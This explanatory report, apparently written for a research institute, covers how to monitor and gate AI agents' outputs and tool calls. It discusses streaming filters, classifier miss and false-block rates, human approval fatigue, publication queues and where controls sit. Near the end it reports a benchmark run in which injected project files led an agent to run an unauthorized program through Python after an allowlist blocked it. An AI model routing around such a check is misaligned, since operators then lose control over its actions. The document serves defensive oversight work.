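Two details of the settings can weaken a policy without anyone noticing. If staff write their own list without the entry "$defaults", their list replaces Anthropic's built-in rules instead of adding to them. In the "soft deny" list, this would remove the built-in rule against force-pushing. One user's exception can also override the organization's "soft deny" rule, so the institute should not use "soft deny" for limits that individual researchers are not allowed to change.

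Plain-language rules can also fail to cover the right tools. Yan had a model sort tools into categories by their descriptions and then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have covered and blocked 4% of the others. After writing a rule, staff should ask the agent to break it in a test environment with each tool that could break it.

Amara's permission should also expire when the task is finished. If it stays in the settings, an agent she asks in January to "tidy up the queue" could cancel an October job she had decided to keep, and the check would find written permission for it.

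## Holding text back until it has been checked

People who chat with an AI model want to read the answer while the model is still writing it. This makes the answer hard to filter, because it may become harmful only with its last words. Suppose the institute has agreed not to name a new partner yet, and a chatbot on its website tells a visitor: "The partner makes river sensors. It is based in Tromsø. It has eleven employees." No single sentence identifies the partner, but all three together might. A filter can't detect this from the first sentence alone. It can if it reads the whole answer, but then the visitor has to wait.

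An operator can time the check in three ways:

- Check the whole text. The harness shows nothing until the model has finished and the filter has read everything.
- Check each sentence and wait. The model pauses after every sentence while the filter reads the text so far.
- Check while the model writes the next sentence. New text goes into a buffer that the reader can't see, and the harness shows each sentence once the filter has cleared it.

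### The release boundary

In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) uses the term "release boundary" for the line between text the operator still holds and text that has gone to the reader. A web post crosses this line all at once, but a streamed answer crosses it piece by piece. The harness therefore has to check each new piece together with the text so far before releasing or withholding it.

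If the harness releases each piece of text before checking it, the filter may detect every violation and still fail, because the reader already has the piece that completed the violation. Testers can easily miss this fault if they check only whether the filter detected the violation.

Frost gives the example of a rule that forbids any text containing both the word "color" and the word "shape":

| New piece | Text so far | Contains "color"? | Contains "shape"? | Decision |
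|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s " | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Yes | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes | Yes, for now | Withhold |

The second piece turns "color" into "colors", which the rule allows. The last piece might have become "shapes" in the same way, but the harness has to decide before the next text arrives. Checking unfinished text therefore causes some false blocks that checking the whole text would avoid.

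The filter also has to take earlier pieces into account, since neither word breaks the rule alone. It can reread the whole text each time, but this gets slower as the text grows. Frost's program tracks partial matches instead. For a text of 16,384 characters in pieces of 64, it took 30 milliseconds, and rereading took 97. With pieces of 512 characters, rereading was faster. The program made the same decisions as rereading in all of about 202,000 test cases. But this precision is possible only for fixed patterns, such as a list of passwords, and the program would not detect that three sentences together identify a partner.

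Withholding one piece doesn't retract those already released. If the filter stops the third sentence about the partner, the visitor may not have enough information to draw a conclusion, but if it stops a table of confidential figures halfway, the visitor keeps the first half.

### What each choice costs in time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a filter that checks each sentence while the model writes the next one. They also give formulas for the total time under each of the three choices. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the answer, *M* the number of sentences, *D* the time for one check and *v* the number of tokens the model writes per second:

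- Whole text: *N*/*v* + *D*
- Each sentence, with waiting: *N*/*v* + *M* × *D*
- Each sentence, with overlap: *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × *W* + *D*

*W* is the time left on a check when the model finishes writing the next sentence. It equals *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*, or zero if that is negative. If the model takes longer to write a sentence than the filter takes to check one, only the last check adds delay.

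The average answer in their test had 160 tokens and 16 sentences, and a check took 0.036 seconds. The sentences are short because the program also ends them at commas. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, the model takes 0.2 seconds to write a sentence, so *W* is zero. At 500 tokens per second, it takes 0.02 seconds. Each check then takes 0.016 seconds longer than writing a sentence, which adds 0.24 seconds over 15 checks.

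The table also gives the time until the first words appear, which the totals don't show. It leaves out any delay before the model starts to write.

| | Total at 50 tokens/s | First words | Total at 500 tokens/s | First words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.20 s | 0.02 s | 0.32 s | 0.002 s |
| Whole text | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Each sentence, waiting | 3.78 s | 0.24 s | 0.90 s | 0.06 s |
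| Each sentence, overlap | 3.24 s | 0.24 s | 0.60 s | 0.06 s |

At 50 tokens per second, checking the whole text takes as long in total as checking with overlap, but the reader waits over three seconds for the first words instead of a quarter of a second. For a 1,000-token answer, the wait with a whole-text check would be 20 seconds. At 500 tokens per second, the whole short answer appears after about a third of a second, and few readers would notice the difference. An operator with a fast model and short answers can therefore check the whole text.

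The formulas give only estimates. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded answers instead of timing a live service, and they assumed that the sixteenth check takes no longer than the first, although the filter has more to read by then. Sixteen checks also use more computing power than one.

### How well filters judge unfinished text

On five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, or about 20 tokens. It wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe answers on average, and 15.2% on the worst test set. One reason for these false stops is that a filter that makes 16 decisions per answer has 16 chances to make a mistake.

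A filter seems to need training on unfinished text to catch unsafe answers early. When Yu and colleagues trained their filter, SentGuard, only on complete conversations, it caught 54% of unsafe answers at the first sentence on one test set. After they added partial answers to the training data, it caught 83%. On complete answers, SentGuard scored almost the same overall as Qwen3Guard, an existing filter (88.7 and 88.5 out of 100), so its main advantage is that it reacts sooner.

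Another approach is to predict how a text will continue. "Her home address is" contains nothing private, but most completions would reveal something private. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train a filter called StreamGuard. They took unfinished answers, had four models write four continuations each, and used another model to rate how harmful the results were. StreamGuard learned to predict the average rating from the unfinished text alone.

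Their largest version stopped 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers on time, stopped 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. It also wrongly stopped 4.5% of safe answers that resembled unsafe ones. Training it on the worst continuation instead of the average raised the share stopped on time to 95.1%, but it then wrongly stopped 6.8% of the safe answers.

"On time" means by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins. If the harness shows every word immediately, the reader may have read most of that sentence before the filter reacts, so the figure is most meaningful for a harness that holds back each sentence until it has been checked. The filters tested were fast enough to check every token, because each decision took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds and a model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token.

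### Stopping after *k* harmful tokens

An operator can choose how much evidence a filter needs before it stops an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that checks each token as it arrives and stops the answer once it has counted *k* harmful ones. If *k* is small, one misclassified token can stop a safe answer. A larger *k* prevents isolated mistakes from doing this, but a harmful answer may then end before the count reaches *k*.

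With the smallest *k*, the monitor missed about 1% of harmful answers, and about 16% of the answers it stopped were safe. As *k* increased, misses rose to about 9%, while the share of stopped answers that were safe fell to about 2%. Since 44% of the answers in the dataset were harmful, this means the share of all safe answers that the monitor stopped fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%. In ordinary use, where harmful answers are rare, most stops would be mistakes at either setting.

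After reading only 18% of the tokens on average, the monitor matched the accuracy of filters that read the whole answer. The harmful answers averaged about 416 words, so 18% would be about 75 words. Readers would already have seen those words unless the harness held them back.

Li and colleagues recommend a small *k* for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people. The length of the harmful part also matters, because a monitor that waits for five flagged tokens could release a whole password, which may be only a few tokens long. A fixed rule is better for passwords. The count also never resets, so if the monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000, a safe report of 5,000 tokens will collect about five false hits and could be stopped at *k* = 5. StreamGuard avoids this by requiring two unsafe judgments in a row.

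### A deployed example: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. In automated tests of the 2025 version, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7%. The refusal rate on harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

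The 2025 version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer alone. An answer can be hard to judge without the question. "Yes, the one in Tromsø" is harmless unless the visitor has just asked whether a certain company is the institute's partner. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore designed a system that reads both together:

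1. A linear probe, which reuses numbers the model computes anyway, monitors every conversation while the model writes.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate and more expensive classifier reads the conversation too. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

The researchers ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it made decisions without acting on them. Out of a million queries, the second classifier would read about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, or 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1% more computing power. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005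 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the older design.

The new design accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Refusals are also rare because the subject is narrow, and few people ask about anything close to weapons.

A broader filter interferes much more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company preferred many false alarms to delaying the model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, this cut biology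 interventions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually get through, but the classifier still intervenes in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

In September, Anthropic said some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). These percentages measure how often the filters intervene, not how much harm they miss. One of the few published figures on misses is that an updated classifier blocked a particular bypass in over 99% of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026), but we can infer little from this about other bypasses.

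When Fable 5's filter flags a request, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of refusing. A false alarm therefore usually leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer.

### When nobody is waiting for the first words

The institute's agent finishes a post, an email or a pull request before anyone outside can read it, so the filter can check the whole text and doesn't need to detect harm partway through. The institute can also use a slower, better model for the check. A 30-second wait would drive visitors away from a chatbot, but it makes no difference to a web post that took the agent an hour of work.

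The institute can gain more time by keeping each finished text in a queue for a holding period, even if the checks found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the researcher can look at the text, and the filter can compare it with other texts that are waiting or that the agent published recently. If the agent spreads the three sentences about the partner over three posts, a filter that reads each post separately will probably miss the problem.

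### A publication queue for the institute

The queue could work like this:

1. The agent submits a finished text. Only the queue's account can publish or send, and it stores the exact version it received, so the agent can't change the text after the check.
2. Fixed rules search for passwords, private phone numbers and the names of confidential partners. A password sends the text back to the agent. A partner's name makes the text doubtful, because the researcher may have permission to use it.
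3. A model reads the whole text together with the researcher's request and a description of what is confidential. It gives a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
4. The text waits for its holding period. The researcher who asked for it gets a notice with the full text and the recipients.
5. The fixed rules and the model check the text once more just before release, in case the list of confidential partners has changed.

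| Text | What the checks read | Shortest hold | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly job count from a template | The text, with fixed rules only | None | The queue |
| Web post | The finished page with its images, links and downloads | One working hour | The researcher who asked for it |
| Email to an outsider | The text, recipients, attachments and any older messages quoted below | Ten minutes | The researcher who asked for it |
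| Pull request to an outside project | Every changed file, the description and the notes saved with each change | One working hour | A researcher who knows the code |

The queue has to hold the push as well as the pull request, because the agent usually uploads the changed files to a public copy of the project before it opens the request. Anyone can read the files as soon as they are uploaded.

The hold for posts and pull requests counts only working hours, so a post queued at 4:45 p.m. on a Friday, 15 minutes before closing, can go out at 9:45 a.m. on Monday at the earliest. If nobody releases a text within two working days, it becomes a draft again, so that a researcher's absence doesn't count as agreement. A researcher who needs to warn users about a server failure can skip the hold but not the checks, or can post the warning by hand.

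### Who sees the doubtful texts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that needs little compute and has two thresholds, with a model that needs more compute run only when the score falls between them. The institute could pass texts that score below 0.2, return those above 0.9 to the agent with reasons, and give the rest to a stronger model. If that model's result is also unclear, a person decides. Staff can adjust these starting thresholds so that they have time to read the doubtful texts.

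The reviewer should be someone who knows whether the information is confidential, such as the partnership's manager, with a deputy to cover holidays. The researcher who wanted the post may be too eager to see it published. The reviewer needs the full text with the doubtful passage marked, the original request, and the filter's reason for holding the text. The researcher should also learn immediately that the text is waiting for review and why.

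We can use the earlier figures for web posts to estimate how much human review is worthwhile. The expected unrecoverable loss from an unchecked post is 4 dollars. If the model catches 83% of harmful posts, 68 cents of that loss remains. At 60 dollars an hour, a ten-second look by the researcher costs 17 cents, so it is worthwhile if it catches at least a quarter of the harmful posts the model missed. A careful two-minute reading costs 2 dollars, which is more than it could save on an average post that the model has cleared.

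Doubtful posts, however, can be worth a two-minute reading. Suppose one post in 20 is doubtful, and these posts contain half of the harm that would otherwise get past the model. Each doubtful post then carries an expected loss of $6.80, well above the cost of reading it. The reading would still be worthwhile if these posts contained only 15% of that harm, provided the reader caught all of it. If the agent writes 60 texts for outsiders a month, about three will need a careful reading.

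Suppose a researcher asks the agent on Friday at 4:30 to post a note that the river figures will be late. The agent writes that they will be two weeks late because the partner's sensors failed, and it names the partner. The fixed rules find the name and mark the note as doubtful. On Monday at 9:10 the partnership manager removes the name and the reason, leaving only the new date. The corrected note passes the checks, the researcher approves it, and the queue publishes it at 10:10. Visitors learn about the delay one working day later than they might have. If waiting until Monday is too late, the researcher can write a one-line note by hand on Friday.

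## Measuring misses and false blocks, and comparing them with human review

Many of the institute's estimates rely on the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic published for Claude Code's auto mode when it introduced the feature in March 2026. Before relying on such figures, an operator should find out how many cases they come from, what they would mean in its own work, and whether human reviewers would do better.

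### What the second stage trades

Besides the 10,000 staff tool calls and 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Acceptable calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the acceptable calls and about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick stage flags. Suppose ten of 10,000 calls are unauthorized. The quick stage alone would block about 850 acceptable calls and nine unauthorized ones. Both stages together would block about 40 acceptable calls and eight unauthorized ones. In this example, adding the second stage avoids roughly 800 false blocks for each additional unauthorized call it lets through.

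The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for leaks is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but it covers only artificial leaks of the kinds in the test. Adding more artificial cases would narrow it further without making the cases more realistic. The classifier's miss rate also depends on how people phrase their requests, and it was far higher in the later tests with ambiguous requests.

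### Rare dangers and long runs

In the example above, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and auto mode blocks about 48 of 10,000 actions. Only about eight of those blocks stop a dangerous action. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

| Dangerous actions | Blocks per 10,000 actions | Right blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 123 | 83 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 8 | 17% |
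| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | 1 | 2% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows, but staff who judge it by the blocks they see would praise it in the first row and probably switch it off in the last.

For the same reason, the number of blocks reveals little about how well a check works. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But a 0.4% false-block rate alone would produce the same 10% if each session had about 26 checked calls. Someone has to review the blocks to find out whether they are right. One Gusto engineer did this for his own sessions and found the blocks justified.

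False blocks also add up over long runs. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At one tool call every ten seconds, it would make about 2,500 calls. If a tenth of them went to the classifier, and each had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one false block would be 1 − 0.996²⁵⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. But a classifier that wrongly blocks a command will probably block it again when the agent repeats it, so the false blocks would be concentrated in fewer nights.

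If a false block ended the run, almost two thirds of such nights would end early. In auto mode, the agent usually only has to retry after a false block. If a retry takes a minute, a check with a false-block rate of 4% would delay the agent by about ten minutes a night. This is much better than a check with a tenth of that rate, 0.4%, that stops the run at a false block. Anyone testing a check should therefore also record how often the agent finishes its task after a false block and how much time it loses.

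### Auto-review's figures

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review look better in some ways, but Trębacz and colleagues measured them differently. Their snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, doesn't show how many denials were right or whether any approvals were wrong.

OpenAI measured false blocks by comparing Auto-review's decisions with requests its staff had approved by hand in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is roughly an upper limit on its false-block rate, since staff may have approved some of those requests by mistake. That is about twice auto mode's 0.4%. But if the count includes all the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, Auto-review denied only 0.07%, about a sixth of auto mode's rate. A fair comparison would require running both products on the same calls.

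The miss rates for overeager actions aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Auto-review caught 90.3% of these actions, and auto mode caught 83%. Auto-review also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

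In a third test, Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but this measure is lenient because a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in it. A check that catches only half of all harmful actions would catch 97% of runs that contain five of them, if its errors are independent. Some of those harmful actions might already have taken effect before the first rejection.

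### What people approve

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article. These rates don't by themselves prove that users are careless, because if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users refuse a larger share of prompts than Auto-review does.

People refuse many of an agent's actions for reasons unrelated to danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

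What people do to avoid prompts is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. These reports can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people don't usually report sessions where nothing goes wrong.

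Attackers could take advantage of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries.

### The tester study

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, someone has to plant one. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

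| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, or 5%. An operator who added a person who reviews like the average tester to auto mode would therefore reduce misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

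The testers also caught fewer planted commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester received only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the late group.

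Anthropic paid for this study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably look more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may be why auto mode did better here than on Anthropic's 52 real cases. The published results leave out how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they compare the testers with auto mode only on misses.

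The gap is so large that these objections probably don't reverse it for people who click through prompts. But people in general may catch more than one dangerous action in seven. In Yan's simulated day, people who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the excessive ones, though they had only 18 decisions to make.

### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

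Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they are and what they were working on. Manual approval would look worse than it is if people kept it for their riskiest work, and better than it is if careful people preferred it.

The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, and six in each mode contain serious harm. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. The real flagging rates may well be similar, but this comparison is still weaker evidence than the tester study, where both sides judged the same commands.

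Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

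The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so the improvement seems to apply to new attacks. But a check can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so the institute would also want the new version's false-block rate. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

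### Would careful experts do better?

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what careful review can do. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests. In one example, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note led the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could spot the problem.

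Each group of 20 people used a different approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

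Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only organized the same facts better, may have made no difference, since the interval for its effect includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused one in seven legitimate ones.

Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive when violations are rare. Careful review of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would also take 6.6 hours, at 33 seconds each.

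Expertise may help less than one would hope. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This may be because they use agents more, though the difference remained after adjusting for usage. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without a close look. These results are all self-reported, but few people would exaggerate their carelessness.

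Experts may also adopt the agent's view without realizing it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with an AI agent on a policy question. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

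Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial involved no dangerous commands. Still, the result is a reason to have someone outside the session review serious actions, and to show the reviewer the user's request before the agent's argument for the action.

None of these studies tested experts who had enough time and good information to look for rare dangerous actions in their own projects. Such experts may well do better than auto mode, especially when the decision depends on something only they know. The institute can plan on this kind of review for a few actions a week, but probably not for dozens a day.

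### What people do with whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent intends to achieve, and the user sees it while still thinking about the task.

However, the 39% does not measure how often users caught something dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who wants any change to a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and describes it, so asking for a different chart color would presumably count as a rejection.

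Other evidence suggests that people often review plans superficially too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them, or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could reverse it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Felder and colleagues also cite another system, in which engineers approved 82% of plans.

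They then built a tool that presents the agent's assumptions and steps separately, so people can comment on each one. In a test with 16 developers, people using the tool devoted a larger share of their comments to what the software should do and how to verify it, but their reviews took longer.

Plan review can't replace an action check, because agents often deviate from their plans, but it can make the check easier by establishing what the user wants. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumed that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. In that simulation, reducing prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered. A sensible target for the institute would be one plan and two or three prompts about irreversible steps per task.

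### Testing a guardrail

The institute could test its own check in the following way:

1. **Ordinary calls.** Run the check on at least 1,000 of the agent's own calls without letting it block anything. Two people who know the work then decide whether each block would have been right. Past approvals are no substitute for their judgment, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. If four of 1,000 acceptable calls trigger a block, the true false-block rate is probably between 0.2% and 1%.
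2. **Harmful calls.** Collect the agent's real mistakes and near misses, then add invented cases for every class of action, including vague requests and targets with similar names. Put half of them aside so that nobody uses them to adjust the check. Catching all of 30 different cases still allows for a true miss rate of almost 10%, and catching all of 60 allows for about 5%.
3. **The base rate.** The test needs many more harmful calls than ordinary work contains. Staff should therefore estimate from later reviews how many real calls are unauthorized, and use this to calculate how many blocks to expect in a month and how many of them will be right.
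4. **Severity.** Report misses separately for minor, serious and irreversible harm. If a check catches all of 90 minor cases but only five of ten serious ones, its overall miss rate is 5%, while it misses half of what matters most.
5. **The reviewers.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how quickly people approve actions and how often they reject them, and having someone assess a sample of their decisions. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system stops before they take effect. These have to be rare. A model that judges each call separately won't become more alert because half of the test cases are harmful, but a person will.
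6. **Changes.** Repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions, including the cases it used to get right. In Apollo's retest, the improved classifier missed some attacks that the old one had caught.

### A threshold for each class of action

Many checks produce a score and block an action when the score reaches a threshold the operator chooses. The operator can set the threshold to keep false blocks at a fixed rate, such as 1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors with thresholds set this way on two collections of harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the limit on both, but the amount of harm the monitors detected varied a lot, depending on whether the underlying model had been trained for that kind of detection. Fixing the false-block rate therefore doesn't limit misses, and the institute needs harmful test cases from each class to measure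 them.

The threshold should also depend on the harm a miss would do. Auto mode's two stages, for example, amount to a strict and a lenient threshold. Out of 1,000 acceptable calls, the quick stage flags about 85, and the reasoning stage clears 81 of them. Out of 100 unauthorized calls, the quick stage flags about 93, and the reasoning stage wrongly clears about ten of them. Auto mode lets all the cleared calls run. An operator building a similar check could also let them run for most actions, but send them to a person when a mistake would do serious harm.

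Suppose one call in 1,000 is unauthorized and a person spends two minutes, costing 2 dollars, on each cleared call. For every 1,000 calls, this review costs about 162 dollars and covers an average of about 0.1 unauthorized calls. If the person always recognizes an unauthorized call, the extra review is worthwhile once the unrecoverable harm from one such call exceeds about 1,560 dollars. That threshold rises to about 3,100 dollars if the person recognizes half of them, and to over 11,000 dollars if the person catches 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

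The institute put the unrecoverable harm from a bad web post at $4,000. At that figure, the extra review is worthwhile for posts if the reviewer catches at least 39% of the harmful ones. Volunteers with the better screens in Hossain and colleagues' study caught a much larger share, though under easier conditions. If the agent writes 60 texts for outsiders a month, the reviewer would have about five to read, few enough to read properly.

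For a project script that could do $200 of unrecoverable harm, the reasoning stage should decide alone. The institute doesn't need a model to check a file edit that staff can undo. The dollar limits are rough and could easily be half or twice as high, because the difference between the two stages' miss rates comes from only five or six of Anthropic's 52 cases.

Some engineers who use auto mode every day already make similar distinctions. At Gusto, one engineer checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of the engineering platform doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Vorwerck interviewed them for Anthropic's website, so their satisfaction with the product proves little. But they set their limits based on the consequences of a mistake, and the institute can set its thresholds the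 same way.

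## Finding the actions that no check sees

A check's miss rate leaves out the actions that take a route without a check, so operators have to measure coverage separately.

Suppose 60% of an agent's harmful actions reach a check that misses 5% of them. The check stops 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, of all harmful actions, and the other 43% take effect. Making the check perfect would lower that share to 40%, whereas extending the same check to 90% of harmful actions would lower it to 14.5%.

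This calculation counts harmful actions, not routes, because checks could cover 80% of the routes and still miss most harmful actions. A block can even push the agent toward an unchecked route. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which misleading project files told Qwen Code to run an unauthorized program. The agent's list of permitted commands blocked the program. The agent finished its legitimate work and then ran the same program through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. The agent met every requirement of the task, so a test of the finished work alone would have found nothing wrong.

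Computer security had this principle long before AI agents. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) cites Anderson's three criteria for a component that controls access: it must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder called the first of these "complete mediation" in 1975.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes from a model's decision to an effect. Some are calls to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to the agent. Others are programs the agent starts, direct network connections, and work the agent hands to a helper agent or a scheduler. A few involve no tool call, for example when the harness acts directly on text in the model's answer.

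The researchers then worked out which routes a control could check from each of eight placements. One placement is a gateway, a program that tool calls pass through to reach a tool server. Another is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out other programs' requests to open files or use the network.

| Placement | Routes checked, of 15 | What the control can examine |
|---|---|---|
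| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool calls over the network | 1 | The content of each request |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | The content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | The content of each request |
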